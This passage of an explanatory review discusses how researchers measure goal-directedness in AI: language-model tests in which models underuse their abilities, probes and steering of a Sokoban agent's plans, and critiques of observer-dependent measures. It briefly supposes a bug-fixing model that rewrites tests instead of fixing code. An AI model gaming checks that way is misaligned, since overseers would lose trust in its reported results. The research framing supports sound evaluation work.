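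Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all now old. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Everitt and colleagues separately checked whether longer conversations caused the drop in performance, and found that they explained at most part of it.

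The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. In another test, a tower of blocks kept falling down at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, higher-scoring models tended to persist longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that the answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its full ability.

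This method handles failure better than any potential or attractor does, because a model can score highly without reaching the goal. It assumes that the model knows how to put the parts together. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always did, though on three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also measures only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may lack motivation, or it may have learnt another goal in training, such as keeping its answers short and finishing quickly, and a low score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

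Developers could check separately whether the model fixing a bug can find the fault and whether it can write the correction. If it can do both but rewrites the tests when given the whole job, they can rule out a lack of ability as the reason.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence that a network uses an internal plan to choose its actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learnt the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it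 runs through them three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the 32 numbers at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did much better than ones that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. While the network was running, several routes at a time grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer route that worked replaced a short one that was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the predicted plans became steadily more accurate.

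They then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the activations for the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for moving along the long route to the activations at its start. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

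| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random pattern | Box's route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the network uses these representations to choose its moves, which Arghal and colleagues could not establish for the language model. The representations meet Okasha's condition that an inner representation must help to cause the behaviour, which the critic in CoinRun did not meet. During training, the plans became readable at about the time when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

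The agent still solved the level after losing its preferred route, which is good evidence that it was pursuing a goal. But the experiment changed only the route. In every level, training had rewarded pushing the boxes onto the targets, so the results can't distinguish that goal from others that might coincide with it. The network is also unusually easy to interpret, because its layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

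### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that any measure of goal-directedness is objective, offer several examples against the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. In one, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does brings it closer to cheese, so a determined search counts the same as aimless wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it chooses actions by chance. That policy predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese.

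That answer is technically correct, but a score of 0 for every behaviour means only that this maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The example shows a different weakness, which is that the measure can't detect the goal of a hungry mouse searching an empty maze. The mouse probably does want cheese, like the salmon that seems to be trying to reach a dried-up stream. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent. An experimenter can get evidence by putting cheese in some of the mazes and measuring the mouse there.

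In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The theorem's reasoning gives 0 here too if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole. If the utility also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, a mouse that hurries could score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly conclude that the answer depends on how one sets up the model.

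Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem of how specifically to state a goal, such as whether a mouse seeks this cheese or any cheese. The same problem arises on the windy board, where the goal of reaching the nearest squares predicted the agent's behavior better than the goal that defined its reward. Blocking the nearest squares would show whether the agent also heads for the others. Rajcic and Søgaard add that an agent may not represent its whole goal. A mouse could find cheese by searching for something yellow, so a probe for "cheese" would find nothing.

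The measure also treats everything except the agent as fixed. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, so predicting what either mouse will do requires working out what each expects the other to do. This calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, which limits how well the measure can be used in practice on agents that work in groups.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices by the observer. The first is where the system ends. In a game-playing program, the agent could be the whole network, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones treated as part of the surroundings. The second is which variables to include when judging whether the system causes its own actions. The third is what counts as a meaningful goal, since even a broken thermostat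 that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could be said to have the goal of doing so. The fourth is what counts as adapting. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs but always gives the same response to the same input, so an observer could count it as adapting or not. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and they describe the choice of frame as arbitrary.

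The term "frame" comes from physics, where a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground. Physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and observers in every frame agree about whether two trains will collide. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so they have no such rules. But we can still compare what descriptions in different frames predict. One person may say that the CoinRun agent has the goal of going right, and another that it is a device that runs right and jumps over obstacles. Both will predict that it runs past the coin. Someone who says that it wants the coin will wrongly predict that it goes to the coin. The choice of frame is therefore less arbitrary than it sounds, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a way to choose between frames.

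A measure can thus depend on the observer's choices and still yield testable predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations. The two approaches complement each other, since researchers can use simulations to separate goals that usually coincide.

### What the measures take from physics

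Orseau and colleagues use probability theory. Everitt and colleagues' tests resemble those psychologists use to study motivation in people, and probes come from research on neural networks. None of these methods involves a physical action, the heat a system gives off, a Markov blanket or expected free energy.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness borrows from physics. In matter at temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes derived such formulas by choosing the most random distribution consistent with what is known, such as the average energy. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same principle to choices, with utility in place of −E and β in place of 1/kT. A mouse that chooses at random corresponds to very hot matter, and one that always gets the cheese to matter at absolute zero.

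The borrowed formula can't distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. Suppose someone points a magnetic field left or right at random, and a tiny magnet can point either way. If pointing against the field takes 1.39 kT more energy than pointing along it, the magnet will line up with the field 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for lining up and −1 for not, the magnet scores 0.193 nats, the same as the mouse. Comparing a goal description with a device description is more useful here, because "it points along the field" is at least as simple as "it wants to line up with the field" and predicts the magnet just as well. To tell the mouse from the magnet, one could put a wall in front of the cheese and see whether the mouse goes round it.
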